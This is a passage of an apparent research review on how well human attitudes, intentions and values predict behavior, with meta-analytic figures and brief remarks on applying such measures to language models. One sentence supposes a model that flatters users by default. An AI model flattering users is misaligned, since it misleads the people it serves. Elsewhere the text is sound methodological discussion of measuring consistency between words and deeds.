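Compatible questions and longer lists of acts don't account for some acts being much harder than others. Donald Campbell proposed in 1963 that psychologists should use this difficulty to measure attitudes, and in 2010 Florian Kaiser, Katarzyna Byrka and Terry Hartig revived the idea as the "Campbell paradigm". The difficulty of an act includes the time, money and effort it takes, and the discomfort of breaking a social norm. In this paradigm, the more difficulty a person will accept for the sake of an attitude, the stronger that attitude is.

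Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, compare this to a mathematics test. A student who can do integration can presumably also add, but many students who can add cannot integrate. Likewise, someone who goes without a car for the sake of the environment should also recycle paper, while plenty of people who recycle paper keep a car. Campbell used a strict version of this idea, the Guttman scale, on which anyone who performs a difficult act necessarily performs all the easier ones. Real people are not so orderly, so Kaiser and his colleagues replaced it with the Rasch model, which deals in probabilities:

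ln(P / (1 − P)) = attitude − cost

Here P is the probability that a person performs the act, and P / (1 − P) is the odds. The natural logarithm, ln, puts the odds on a scale where zero means an even chance and values can be positive or negative. If a person's attitude equals the cost of an act, she is as likely to do it as not, and each extra unit of attitude multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

If a person has an attitude of 1 and an act has a cost of −2, the difference is 3, the odds that she does it are about 20 to 1, and the probability is .95. For an act with a cost of 2, the difference is −1 and the probability is .27. If the easy act is saying that she supports a cause and the hard one is giving up her weekends for it, she will nearly always say she supports it but will usually stay at home. On this account, her attitude is the same in both cases and the difference in her behavior comes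 from the cost.

The same equation gives a rough estimate of how much harder it was for LaPiere's proprietors to turn the couple away than to write "no" on a form. Of the visited establishments that answered, 92% wrote "no", which is log odds of about 2.5. One refusal in 251 visits is log odds of about −5.5. If all the proprietors had the same attitude, and the letter and the visit concerned the same guests, refusing in person must have been about 8 units harder than refusing by mail. That is twice the difference between the easy and the hard act in the last example.

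Campbell considered a proprietor truly inconsistent only if they turned the couple away and later wrote that Chinese guests were welcome. LaPiere recorded only one refusal and one "yes" among the places he had visited, so at most one establishment could have done this.

An act's cost also affects how strongly it correlates with an attitude. If half of a group has an attitude of 1 and the other half has an attitude of −1, 73% of the first half and 27% of the second will do an act with a cost of 0, which gives a correlation of .46. For an act with a cost of −4, the figures are 99% and 95%, and the correlation is only .13. An act with a cost of 4 also gives .13, because hardly anyone does it. The attitude multiplies the odds of acting by the same amount in all three cases, but the two halves can't differ much when almost everyone or almost no one acts. A researcher who studies a very easy or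 very hard act will therefore find a weak correlation even if the attitude's effect on the odds is unchanged.

Kaiser, Kibbe and Hentschke (2021), in *Offsetting behavioral costs with personal attitude*, looked for signs that people need stronger attitudes to perform more demanding acts. In two studies, with 396 and 252 people, those who had performed more demanding acts also professed stronger attitudes, as the Rasch model predicts. But the direction of causation is uncertain, because people who have gone to a lot of trouble for a cause may come to value it more, if only to feel that the trouble was worthwhile.

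### The charge of circularity

The calculation for LaPiere's proprietors is weak because the only evidence that refusing in person cost them 8 units more is that hardly any of them did it. Anyone who can choose the costs afterwards can explain any two rates. Similarly, if researchers infer Nora's strong attitude from the difficult things she does for animals, they can't then use that attitude to explain why she does them. Kaiser and Wilson acknowledge that even Campbell considered his proposal circular, and suggest that this is partly why psychologists neglected it for so long.

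Kaiser and Wilson reply by measuring the attitude with one set of responses and using it to predict a different set. They tested this on data from the 1984 American presidential election. Before the vote, 2,257 people had answered 44 questions about their opinions of Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale and their feelings toward them. Kaiser and Wilson combined the answers into a single scale and used it to predict how 1,376 of these people would later say they had voted. Guessing "Reagan" every time would have been right in 58% of cases, while predictions from the attitude scores were right in 87%. The prediction was not circular, because none of the 44 questions asked about voting.

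Voting is a favorable case, though, because the questions concerned the same two candidates as the ballot, and marking a ballot for one candidate is about as hard as marking it for the other. Kaiser and Wilson also point out that theory could not specify the questions' order of difficulty in advance, which the Campbell paradigm normally requires. The election therefore shows that researchers can measure an attitude without circularity, but does little to support the claims about cost.

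To support those claims, researchers also have to predict which acts are harder before they see how many people perform them, and then check that the order holds across the population. The model can fail this test because it assumes that an act is roughly equally hard for everyone in a given society. Nora may be a counterexample. She grew up on lentils, so avoiding meat is easier for her than for most people, and a researcher who assumed it was as hard for her as for the average person would overestimate her concern for animals. For LaPiere's proprietors, researchers might have made an independent check by asking other hotelkeepers how unpleasant they would find it to refuse guests by letter and in person. Without such a check, the idea that refusing guests is harder in person is a plausible but untested explanation of his result.

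The Campbell paradigm also lets researchers include reports of past behavior in the attitude score. This may well improve the score as a measure of a person's general disposition, but it makes the score unsuitable for testing whether people do what they say, because the score already includes some of their behavior.

### Real reasons that explain little variance

If people can have a strong attitude and still not act because the cost is too high, a low share of variance explained is weak evidence that the attitude doesn't affect behavior. Kaiser and Brüggemann (2025) make a related argument about reasons in *Uncovering the relevance of reasons for behavior*. Some people cycle to work to protect the environment, and others do it to save money or keep fit. Some who care about the environment still drive because they live too far away or have children to drop off. The more reasons there are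 for cycling or driving, the less variance any single reason will explain, even if it matters a great deal to the people who act on it.

They propose a different test: the reason should usually be present in people who act and absent in people who do not. Statisticians call the first share sensitivity and the second specificity. An invented example shows how the two tests can diverge. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 commuters cycle:

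| | Cycle | Do not cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Have the environmental reason | 30 | 240 |
| Lack it | 10 | 720 |

The reason is present in 75% of the cyclists and absent in 75% of the others, but its correlation with cycling is only .22, so it explains about 5% of the variance. The correlation is low mainly because cyclists are rare, so the 240 people who have the reason but don't cycle far outnumber the 30 who have it and cycle.

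Kaiser and Brüggemann reanalyzed two earlier datasets and found that the environmental reason tended to be present when people acted and absent when they did not. The pattern was clearer when they set the threshold for having the reason separately for each person instead of for each behavior. They argue well against dismissing a reason merely because its correlation with behavior is small. But their test measures only whether the reason and the act occur together, and the table would look the same if the 30 cyclists had bought their bicycles to save money and started to care about the environment afterwards.

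## Measuring how well attitudes, intentions and values predict conduct

Psychologists have pooled hundreds of studies of how well people's statements predict their conduct, and most of the average correlations fall between .30 and .53. The averages differ partly because the studies covered different kinds of statement and recorded behavior in different ways. A comparison with a language model should therefore use a human average based on the same kind of statement and a similar record of behavior.

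### The theory of planned behavior

Much of the evidence comes from tests of one theory. In the 1970s Fishbein and Ajzen proposed that people do what they intend to do, and that their intentions depend on their attitude toward the act and on what they think others want them to do. This theory suits acts that people can perform at will. Ajzen later extended it to acts people might fail at by adding how much control they think they have, and called the result the theory of planned behavior.

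*Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour* (Armitage and Conner, 2001) explains how the theory's parts fit together. Suppose Nora is deciding whether to go without meat next week.

1. Her beliefs about what would follow, such as less suffering for animals and duller dinners, produce her attitude toward the act.
2. Her beliefs about what her family and friends want, and how far she cares to please them, produce a sense of social pressure, which psychologists call the subjective norm.
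3. Her beliefs about what would help or hinder her, such as the canteen's menu, produce her perceived control.
4. Attitude, pressure and control together produce her intention. Their relative importance varies from one act to another.
5. Her intention leads to the act. Perceived control matters again here, because people who feel capable try harder and because their sense of control may reflect real obstacles.

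The theory treats an attitude as proportional to a sum of products:

attitude ∝ b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + …

Here b is how strongly a person believes that the act will lead to an outcome, and e is how good or bad she considers that outcome. If Nora's belief that she would spare some animals has a strength of 6 out of 7, and she values that outcome at +3, it contributes 18. If her belief that her dinners would be duller has a strength of 5, and she values that outcome at −2, it contributes −10. Her total of 8 is meaningful only relative to other scores. Someone who scores 15, for example, should have a more favorable attitude than Nora. In Armitage and Conner's review, such sums correlated .50 on average with people's direct statements of their attitudes, so the beliefs that researchers list account for only part of the overall evaluation.

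Armitage and Conner pooled 185 tests of the theory published through 1997. Attitude, pressure and control explained 39% of the variance in intentions. Intention and control explained 27% of the variance in behavior, a multiple correlation of .52 (the correlation between what people did and the best prediction from a weighted sum of intention and control). In a 2011 review of health behavior studies by Rosemary McEachan and colleagues, the theory explained 44% of the variance in intentions but only 19% of the variance in behavior.

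Both reviews found that the theory predicts what people say they will do much better than what they do. This is partly because people usually report their attitudes and intentions on the same questionnaire, minutes apart, but act later and somewhere else.

Perceived control adds little to intention as a predictor of behavior. In Armitage and Conner's review, it correlated .37 with behavior by itself, but people who feel in control also tend to intend to act, so adding it to intention explained only another 2% of the variance in behavior. The theory of planned behavior also suggests that intentions should predict behavior better when people have more control, and 9 of the 19 studies that tested this found this effect. People's sense of control may be too inaccurate to test this clearly.

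If attitudes affect behavior only through intentions, then attitudes should not predict behavior among people with the same intention. Conner and Norman tested this with averages from recent reviews. Holding intention constant reduced the correlation between attitude and behavior from .30 to .12. Most of the connection therefore runs through intention, as the theory predicts, but not all of it.

How well a statement predicts behavior also depends on its wording. Armitage and Conner distinguished wishes ("I want to"), intentions ("I intend to") and forecasts ("I will"). Combined with perceived control, wishes had a multiple correlation of .47 with behavior, intentions .57 and forecasts .54, though only three studies had used wishes. In an earlier review, from 1988, forecasts did better than intentions (.57 against .49). People's forecasts may allow for obstacles that their intentions leave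 out, but the evidence that forecasts predict better is mixed. Researchers face the same choice when they question language models, since asking a model what it would do, rather than what it cares about, invites a forecast.

### What the averages describe

*Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (Kraus, 1995) pooled 88 studies and found an average correlation of .38 between attitudes and later behavior. A decade later, *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* combined 797 studies and estimated a correlation of .41 when social pressure and difficulty are average, and .30 when both are one standard deviation above average. If half of the people favor an act and half perform it, a correlation of .41 means that about 71% of those in favor act, and .30 means that 65% do. Pressure and difficulty give people reasons to act, or not to, that are unrelated to whether they approve.

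Glasman and Albarracín (2006) found a much higher average, .52, across 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 participants. They wanted to know how new attitudes come to guide behavior, so they chose studies in which people had only just formed an opinion. The participants were nearly always college students in a laboratory. The opinions concerned puzzles in 31% of the conditions and a proposal for comprehensive exams at the students' university in 46%. Researchers recorded the behavior immediately after the attitude in 44% of the conditions, and within about two weeks in the rest. Acting on a new opinion about a puzzle is much easier than living by a conviction for years, so the .52 average is easy to misuse as an estimate of how well lasting convictions predict behavior.

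Conner and Norman's 2025 review comes closer to everyday conduct. Its averages are .30 for attitudes across 426 studies and .42 for intentions across 465. It combines six earlier reviews of condom use, exercise, driving, children's health and other behaviors, all of which measured the attitude or intention before the behavior. About half of the studies come from McEachan's 2011 review, so the averages depend heavily on it, and some studies may be counted twice because the reviews overlap. The individual reviews range from .27 to .42 for attitudes and from .40 to .58 for intentions, with driving at or near the top for both.

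Paschal Sheeran's 2002 review, which combined ten meta-analyses covering 422 studies, found a higher average correlation of .53 between intentions and behavior. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) found a correlation of .41 across 92 studies of exercise. A reasonable summary is that intentions correlate with later behavior at between .4 and .5, and attitudes at between .3 and .4. Most of this evidence concerns behavior such as exercise, and hardly any concerns honesty or loyalty, which are closer to what people usually want to know about an AI.

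### People who intend to act and don't

A correlation doesn't distinguish someone who plans to act and fails from someone who acts without having planned to. Sheeran separated them in his 2002 review, using studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening. As Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues (2015) report in *Implementation intentions*, the median share of intenders who did not act was 47%, while the median share of non-intenders who acted was only 7%. For two groups of 100 people, those rates look like this:

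| | Acted | Did not act |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to act | 53 | 47 |
| Did not intend to act | 7 | 93 |

Of the 54 people whose behavior did not match their intention, 47 had intended to act but did not. Sheeran and Webb attribute the gap between intentions and behavior mainly to such people, whom they call "inclined abstainers". Intentions not to act predicted behavior much better than intentions to act.

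That asymmetry probably depends partly on the kind of act. Getting a cancer screening takes deliberate effort, so people who don't intend to have one only need to do nothing. When an act tends to happen unless someone prevents it, such as finishing a bag of crisps, an intention not to do it may be harder to keep than an intention to do it. A model's promise not to flatter users could be easy or hard to keep, depending on whether the model tends to flatter them by default.

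The rates in the table correspond to a correlation of about .50. If 160 of the 200 people had intended to act and neither group's rate had changed, the correlation would have been .37, even though people would have been just as likely to carry out their intentions. A study of people or models should therefore report the two rates as well as the correlation whenever the outcome is yes or no.

Many people who fail to act on an intention seem to have forgotten it. In one study that Prestwich and colleagues describe, 70% of those who had intended to examine their breasts for signs of cancer, but had not, said they had forgotten. People may prefer that explanation to less flattering ones, but forgetting is certainly common. Sheeran and Webb cite an experiment in which 8% of healthy young adults forgot to carry out an intention after a delay of five seconds. That figure rose to 24% when participants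 had to divide their attention.

Other studies of exercise have found similar failure rates. *Beyond the cross-section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which 46% of people who intended to be physically active did not follow through. In *From Intention to Enactment* (2026), more than a third of the Chinese undergraduates who intended to exercise regularly did not later report doing so. The students reported their own exercise, so the true share may have been higher.

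Jekauc and colleagues point out that researchers measure the gap between intention and behavior in two ways. Some use the share of variance in behavior that intentions leave unexplained, which is over 70% for physical activity. Others use the share of people who intend to act but don't, which is 46% for the same behavior.

Counting successes and failures also requires a cutoff. Suppose researchers set it at three meatless days a week. If Nora intended two and managed three, she is counted in the same cell as someone who had no plans and happened to eat little meat. *How we are misinterpreting physical activity intention* describes that cell as including people who exceeded their intentions.

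Jekauc and colleagues' main objection is that most studies compare different people with one another, while an intention–behavior gap usually means that a person fails to do what she herself intended. Suppose Nora usually plans six or seven meatless days a week and has six or seven, while her brother plans one and has one or two. Their intentions correctly predict which of them has more meatless days. But whether Nora has six or seven in a given week might depend entirely on who invites her to dinner, not on what she planned that Monday.

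In one study that Jekauc and colleagues cite, day-to-day changes within each person accounted for about half of the variance in intentions to be physically active and over three-quarters of the variance in daily activity. The averages from the large reviews therefore suit a comparison across many models better than a study of one model across many situations.

### What strengthens the link

Intentions predict behavior better when they are stable. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) summarizes seven studies of physical activity in which researchers measured people's intentions more than once. Intentions correlated .60 with behavior among people whose intentions were one standard deviation more stable than average, and .27 among people whose intentions were one standard deviation less stable. They therefore explained 36% of the variance in behavior in the first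 group and 7% in the second.

Stable intentions predict behavior better partly because a person who changes her mind in March is unlikely to act in June on what she said in January. Sheeran and Webb report that people who are certain of their intentions, or who expect to regret not acting, carry them out more often largely because their intentions change less. They consider stability the best available sign that someone will act. A researcher can't measure stability from a single answer and has to ask again later. For a language model, that means asking in separate conversations, with differently worded questions.

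Kraus studied similar qualities in attitudes. Attitudes predicted behavior better when they were certain, stable, easy to recall and based on direct experience, and when people's feelings and beliefs agreed. The average difference was large, equivalent to correlations of about .20 versus .53 when centered on his overall correlation of .38.

People's intentions also predict behavior better when they rest on their own attitudes rather than social pressure, according to Sheeran and Webb, and when they rest on feelings about the act rather than thoughts about its consequences. Intentions backed by a sense of moral obligation are better predictors too. These findings fit Anthropic's expectation that values an agent endorses will prove sturdier than values imposed from outside. They support it only modestly, though, because the studies are of people, and those who personally favor an act may also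 find it easier to do.

Telling others about an intention can make people less likely to carry it out. Sheeran and Webb describe research that found this effect when the intention served an identity people wanted to have. Apparently, having someone else notice the intention already made them feel like that sort of person. After announcing her intention at the party, Nora might feel so much like a vegetarian that she sees less need to choose the lentils.

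Circumstances also limit people's ability to act on their intentions. Several studies found that intentions predict health behavior less well among people with less money or education, though the results vary with the measure of disadvantage. A parent with two jobs may be as sincere about exercising as a neighbor with a free afternoon and a gym membership. Conflicting goals weakened the link between intentions and behavior in 6 of the 9 physical activity tests listed in Conner and Norman's 2022 review.

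A stronger link between attitudes and behavior is not always a sign of better-considered attitudes. In Glasman and Albarracín's experiments, attitudes predicted behavior better when people had received information on only one side of the issue (an average correlation of .57) than when they had received or thought about both sides (.43). Someone who has never heard a good objection may act very consistently. Askell and colleagues want Claude to have examined its values, which presumably includes considering objections to them, and that examination might make its behavior less predictable at first.

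Asking people to analyze their reasons can also weaken the link between their attitudes and behavior. In a 1986 experiment by Timothy Wilson and Dana Dunn, which Glasman and Albarracín include, attitudes toward puzzles correlated .54 with behavior among people who tried the puzzles and gave their opinion, and .25 among people who first had to explain why they felt as they did. Each group had fewer than 50 people, so neither number is precise, and a similar experiment in 1993 found no difference. Still, a researcher who asks for a justification before recording an attitude may be measuring a different attitude from the one that guides behavior.

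The setting matters for a similar reason. The average correlation between attitude and behavior was .54 when people stated their attitude and acted under similarly private or public conditions, and .37 when one was private and the other public. An audience gives people a reason to adjust what they say or what they do, though a comparison across studies cannot prove that the audience caused the difference.

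Direct experience is one of the best-known influences on how well attitudes predict behavior, but its effect is less straightforward than Kraus's result suggests. Across Glasman and Albarracín's studies, attitudes based on direct experience predicted behavior worse than other attitudes (.41 against .52), but within studies that compared the two directly, they predicted it better. The contradiction disappeared only when Glasman and Albarracín allowed for differences between the studies in whether people had received one-sided information and in how relevant their attitudes were to the act. Allowing for the use of trivial objects such as puzzles was not enough. Comparing averages from different studies can thus make a real effect appear reversed, and comparing people in one set of studies with AI models in another carries the same risk.

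### Reported and observed behavior

In many of the studies behind these averages, people reported their own behavior, which tends to make the link look stronger. Kraus lists self-reports among the features of studies with high correlations. In Armitage and Conner's review, intention and perceived control explained 31% of the variance in behavior across 44 tests that used self-reports, and 20% across 19 tests that used observers or records. McEachan's review found a larger difference for physical activity, 26% against 12%.

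Someone who has said she intends to exercise three times a week may report three sessions even if she did fewer, either because she wants to appear consistent or because she infers what she did from what she usually means to do. Dean's factory workers similarly overstated their attendance at union meetings. Armitage and Conner also describe a 1988 study of tax evasion, in which people's attitudes correlated with the evasion they admitted to but not with the evasion recorded in official documents, even though the researchers had gone to considerable trouble to assure them of anonymity.

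That study is especially relevant to honesty, because dishonest people have a reason to misreport their dishonesty. In another study, from 1991, the theory of planned behavior explained between 12% and 55% of the variance in cheating, shoplifting and lying over six months. The researchers had to rely on people's own reports of how often they had lied, which makes these figures less encouraging.

Inaccurate reports explain only part of the difference. Conner and Norman note in their 2022 review that researchers sometimes ask about one thing and measure another, as when they ask whether people intend to meet an exercise guideline but then record total energy spent. Even a perfectly accurate record of energy spent may not show whether people did what they intended.

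Researchers can usually record a language model's behavior directly, so they should compare their results with the human figures for observed behavior, not the higher figures for self-reported behavior.

### Should psychologists retire the theory?

In a 2014 editorial, Falko Sniehotta, Justin Presseau and Vera Araújo-Soares argued that it was time to retire the theory of planned behavior. They objected that it left most of the variation in behavior unexplained, especially when researchers observed the behavior instead of asking about it, and that it explained little about people who form an intention and then fail to act. They also thought it relied too heavily on conscious reasoning. Influences such as age, habit and social circumstances predict behavior even after researchers control for the theory's variables, although the theory implies that these influences should work through people's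 beliefs and intentions. They also argued that the theory had inspired hundreds of correlational studies but few good experiments, and had done little to help people design ways to change behavior.

Ajzen replied that the theory was "alive and well". He thought his critics had misunderstood it. The theory requires only that people's attitudes and intentions follow from their beliefs, which can be biased or false, so it does not assume that people are rational or well informed. He also does not regard it as a theory of how to change behavior, though people can use it for that. He attributed many disappointing results to poor measurement, intentions that changed after they were measured, and a lack of actual control over the behavior.

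The difference between stable and unstable intentions supports part of Ajzen's defense. But if a researcher can always explain a failed prediction by supposing that the intention changed, no failure could count against the theory. The researcher therefore has to measure the intention again before the act, and measure the person's control over the act independently of the outcome. Sniehotta and his colleagues seem right that the theory explains too little to be a full account of why people act. Its figures can still serve as a benchmark, because a correlation of .42 between intentions and behavior is equally informative whether or not Ajzen has correctly described how intentions arise.

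### Broad values

Participants in most of these studies answered questions about a particular act. Values are broader, and the best-known way of measuring them comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguishes ten: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Universalism is concern for all people and for nature, while benevolence is concern for the people one knows. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, where neighbors such as conformity and tradition tend to go together and opposites such as security and stimulation tend to conflict.

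In this theory, conduct depends on how important a value is to someone relative to her other values. Nearly everyone says that kindness is important, so researchers learn little from the absolute rating. They therefore usually subtract each person's average rating across all the values from her rating of each one. If Nora rates everything as very important, her high rating for universalism does not show that she values it more than the rest.

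Anat Bardi and Schwartz tested how closely values are related to behavior in their 2003 paper *Values and Behavior*. They asked people how often they did things that express each value, and also got ratings from others who knew them well. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the corresponding behavior. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related to it, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only weakly.

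Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms account for much of this variation. Most people help their friends, whether they care about kindness or want to avoid seeming selfish, so people who value benevolence more don't behave very differently from others. Few people feel obliged to go skydiving, so those who go probably want the excitement. A value can thus be weakly correlated with behavior because nearly everyone acts in line with it. The same could be true of a value such as honesty in language models, because developers train all of their models toward similar conduct.

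Later research supports the idea that people trade values off against one another. In a 2017 study of four countries, Schwartz and colleagues found that people acted on a value more when they gave it high priority and less when they prioritized opposing values. Measuring one value alone will therefore miss part of what values contribute to behavior. But the study relied on ratings by the participants or their friends, which are much weaker evidence than a record of what someone did. A friend's ratings may also reflect what a person says about her values rather than how she acts.

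A separate body of research examines the mismatch between people's concern for the environment and their conduct. In 1999 the geographer James Blake used the term "value–action gap" to criticize policies that assumed people would act once they knew enough about environmental problems. He described obstacles that information cannot remove: some people have other priorities, some feel that the problem is not theirs to solve, and others lack the time, money or facilities.

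*Psychological Predictors of Energy Saving Behavior* (2021) reports figures for part of this gap, but for environmental attitudes rather than values in Schwartz's sense. The attitudes had an average correlation of .57 with intentions to save energy, but only .31 with self-reported energy saving. The estimate for actual behavior was .34, with a confidence interval from −.10 to .67. The true correlation could therefore be strong or absent, and the slightly higher estimate doesn't show that people save more energy than they report. Weigel and Newman's comparison of single acts with a combined record remains a better guide to how much a broad concern can predict.

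### Human figures for comparison

The table below gives the main correlations by kind of statement and measure of behavior. The column of correct predictions assumes that half of the people act, and that half make the statement or have predictors that favor action, so guessing would be right 50 times in 100. The rows that combine intention with perceived control use multiple correlations, which are slightly higher than correlations for intention alone would be. Schwartz's values have no row because the results vary too much from value to value for one figure to represent them.

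| Statement | Behavior | Correlation | Correct predictions per 100 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Various acts | .38 | 69 | Kraus |
| Attitude | Average pressure and difficulty | .41 | 71 | *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* |
| Attitude | High pressure and difficulty | .30 | 65 | *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* |
| Newly formed attitude | Mostly laboratory tasks, within two weeks | .52 | 76 | Glasman and Albarracín |
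| Attitude | Mostly health behavior | .30 | 65 | Conner and Norman, 2025 |
| Intention | Mostly health behavior | .42 | 71 | Conner and Norman, 2025 |
| Intention | Various acts, older studies | .53 | 77 | Sheeran and Webb |
| Stable intention | Physical activity | .60 | 80 | Conner and Norman, 2022 |
| Unstable intention | Physical activity | .27 | 64 | Conner and Norman, 2022 |
| Intention and perceived control | Various acts, self-reported | .55 | 78 | Armitage and Conner |
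| Intention and perceived control | Various acts, observed or from records | .44 | 72 | Armitage and Conner |
| Intention and perceived control | Physical activity, self-reported | .51 | 75 | Conner and Norman, 2022 |
| Intention and perceived control | Physical activity, objective measures | .35 | 67 | Conner and Norman, 2022 |
| Environmental attitude | Energy saving, self-reported | .31 | 66 | *Psychological Predictors of Energy Saving Behavior* |

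## Testing whether a changed intention changes behavior

Intentions correlate with later behavior at .4 to .5, but a shared cause, like Nora's vegetarian upbringing, could produce that correlation even if intentions had no effect. An intention may also be only a forecast based on routine, as when a woman who has run three mornings a week for years says she intends to run next week. Sheeran and Webb warn that how well something predicts behavior does not show how much changing it would change behavior.

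To find out whether intentions do anything, researchers have to change them and see what happens.

### How the experiments work

In a 2018 experiment that Conner and Norman describe, Norman and other colleagues randomly assigned students in Britain to receive either persuasive messages about binge drinking or no messages, about a month before they started university. The students who got the messages had weaker intentions to binge drink than the others. Over their first six months at university, they also reported drinking less alcohol and binge drinking less often.

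Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in how much they already drank, who their friends were, and everything else except the messages. Researchers then measure intentions to check that the messages changed them, because otherwise a later difference in drinking would not be evidence about the effect of intentions. They measure drinking last to ensure that the change in intention came first. Researchers can test a language model in a similar way, by changing what it professes and then recording what it does.

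Webb and Sheeran reviewed experiments of this kind ten years before their paper on the intention–behavior gap. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) covers 47 experiments that assigned people at random, produced a statistically significant change in intention, and compared behavior afterwards. On average, the treatments changed intentions by d = 0.66 and behavior by d = 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person exceeded about 75% of the comparison group in intention but only about 64% in behavior.

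Treatments that changed intentions more also changed behavior more. Conner and Norman report a correlation of .57 between the two effects across experiments. We would expect this if intentions affect behavior, but longer or better-designed programs may also produce it by changing intentions and behavior separately.

Webb and Sheeran also used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect on behavior came through intentions. Holding the change in intention constant shrank the treatments' effect on behavior but did not remove it, so intentions seem to be one route among several. Because the researchers randomized the treatment and not the intention, this conclusion assumes that people whose intentions changed more did not also differ in other ways that affected their behavior. Suppose a cooking course makes people keener to eat vegetables and better at preparing them. If the keenest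 students also learn the most, the analysis will overstate the effect of their intentions by including some of the effect of their skill.

The effect on behavior was also larger when people had more control over the act and when researchers measured the behavior within about 11 weeks. It was larger for acts that promote health than for risky ones, which people often do because of the company they are in. It was also typically larger when researchers measured behavior objectively than when people reported it themselves. In correlational studies, self-reports tend to make the link between intention and behavior look stronger. But in an experiment, both groups may exaggerate by similar amounts, so the exaggeration largely cancels out when researchers compare them, while careless reporting still makes the difference harder to detect.

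The experiments used a variety of techniques to change people's intentions, but only incentives had a large effect. Someone who intends to exercise because she is being paid has a real intention, but she may not have come to value exercise. These experiments therefore test whether intentions affect behavior, which is only part of showing that endorsed values do.

### Larger and smaller effects

Later reviews disagree about how much behavior changes when intention changes. In 2012 Rhodes and Dickau pooled 11 experiments on physical activity and found that a change of 0.45 in intention went with a change of only 0.15 in behavior. They concluded that "meaningful changes in intention appear to result in trivial changes in behaviour". *Effective techniques for changing physical activity and healthy eating intentions and behaviour* (McDermott, Oliver and colleagues, 2016) found a much larger effect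 on behavior, 0.41, from a change of 0.64 in intention.

Part of the explanation is that McDermott and colleagues included studies of healthy eating, where the effect on behavior was 0.59, compared with 0.29 for physical activity. They also included some experiments that were not fully randomized. When a study recorded behavior several times, they used the earliest record after the intention measure, to give themselves the best chance of finding an effect. That is a reasonable way to test whether intentions can affect behavior at all, but it probably overstates how long the effect lasts.

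Another 2016 review, by Sheeran and other colleagues, covered 87 treatments that had changed people's attitudes. They changed attitudes by 0.47, intentions by 0.48 and behavior by 0.38. The last column of this table divides the change in behavior by the change in intention or attitude:

| Review | Treatments | What changed first | Change in it (d) | Change in behavior (d) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
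| Webb and Sheeran | 47 | Intention | 0.66 | 0.36 | .55 |
| Rhodes and Dickau | 11 | Intention | 0.45 | 0.15 | .33 |
| McDermott and colleagues | 29 | Intention | 0.64 | 0.41 | .64 |
| Sheeran and colleagues, 2016 | 87 | Attitude | 0.47 | 0.38 | .81 |

The ratio is highest for attitudes, which is odd because attitudes predict behavior less well than intentions do. This is probably because the treatments changed more than attitudes. A message that makes exercise sound enjoyable may also make it sound easier and bring it to mind more often. Studies with better randomization and blinding found larger effects, so poor experimental design is not an obvious explanation.

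All four reviews included only treatments that had succeeded in changing at least what people thought or intended, and treatments in general have smaller effects. Conner and Norman cite a review of 70 interventions based on theories such as planned behavior, which included interventions whether or not they had succeeded. The average effect on intentions in that review was 0.34. McDermott and colleagues found that telling people about the consequences of a behavior strengthened their intentions, but none of the 22 techniques they tested had a significant positive effect on the behavior itself.

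### How much behavior changes for each unit of intention

The drop from 0.66 to 0.36 does not by itself show that intentions control behavior less than correlational studies had suggested. Researchers often treat the drop as a disappointment, though, and Prestwich and colleagues, for example, draw that conclusion from it.

Intentions and behavior correlate at .53 on average in Sheeran's 2002 review, so people whose intentions are one standard deviation stronger do, on average, .53 of a standard deviation more. If the whole correlation is causal, strengthening intentions by 0.66 of a standard deviation should change behavior by .53 × 0.66, or 0.35, and the experiments found 0.36. On this assumption, the effect on behavior has to be smaller than the effect on intention whenever the correlation is below 1. Even the 0.15 that Rhodes and Dickau called "trivial" is close to the effect predicted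 by the correlation of .41 between intentions and exercise, which is .41 × 0.45, or 0.18.

The better reason for doubt comes from 15 further experiments that Webb and Sheeran analyzed separately. As Conner and Norman report, the treatments in these experiments hardly changed intentions at all, by 0.07, and yet they changed behavior by 0.20. Something other than intention must have produced most of that change. Subtracting the weak treatments from the strong ones gives a rough idea of what the extra intention added:

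(0.36 − 0.20) / (0.66 − 0.07) = 0.16 / 0.59 ≈ .27

At that rate, a change of 0.66 in intention accounts for about 0.18 of the change in behavior, or about half the total. The rest would have happened without the change in intention.

Neither .55 nor .27 isolates the effect of intentions on behavior. The .55 comes from dividing one effect by the other, a standard method in economics, where researchers call the randomized treatment an "instrument". The method gives the causal effect only if the treatment influences behavior through intention alone. A program that teaches people to cook, builds their confidence and sends them reminders breaks that condition. The 15 weak treatments suggest that such other influences are common, so .55 is probably too high.

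A different problem with the .27 is that nobody assigned treatments at random to the group of 47 or the group of 15. The two groups may have differed in the people, the acts and the amount of practical help involved. If the treatments that failed to change intentions relied more on reminders and training, subtracting their effect makes the .27 too low.

Chance also biases the comparison. Because the experiments were sorted by whether the measured change in intention was significant, the 47 probably include some in which chance exaggerated the change, and the 15 some in which chance hid it. The true difference in intention between the two sets would then be smaller than 0.59, and the true ratio higher than .27. Strengthening people's intentions by one standard deviation probably changes their behavior by between a quarter and a half of a standard deviation. Correlations may exaggerate this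 effect, but not wildly.

### Teaching students that eating meat is wrong

Most of these experiments concern diet and exercise, which people may want to change for their own benefit. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) instead tested a moral argument and used receipts to check whether it changed students' behavior.

Researchers worked with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half of the discussion groups studied the ethics of eating meat and the others the ethics of giving to charity. The meat groups read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that our enjoyment of meat does not justify the suffering of farmed animals. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms. About a week later, students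 in both conditions received an anonymous questionnaire. The researchers also obtained records of 13,642 campus food purchases that 495 of the students made before and after the class.

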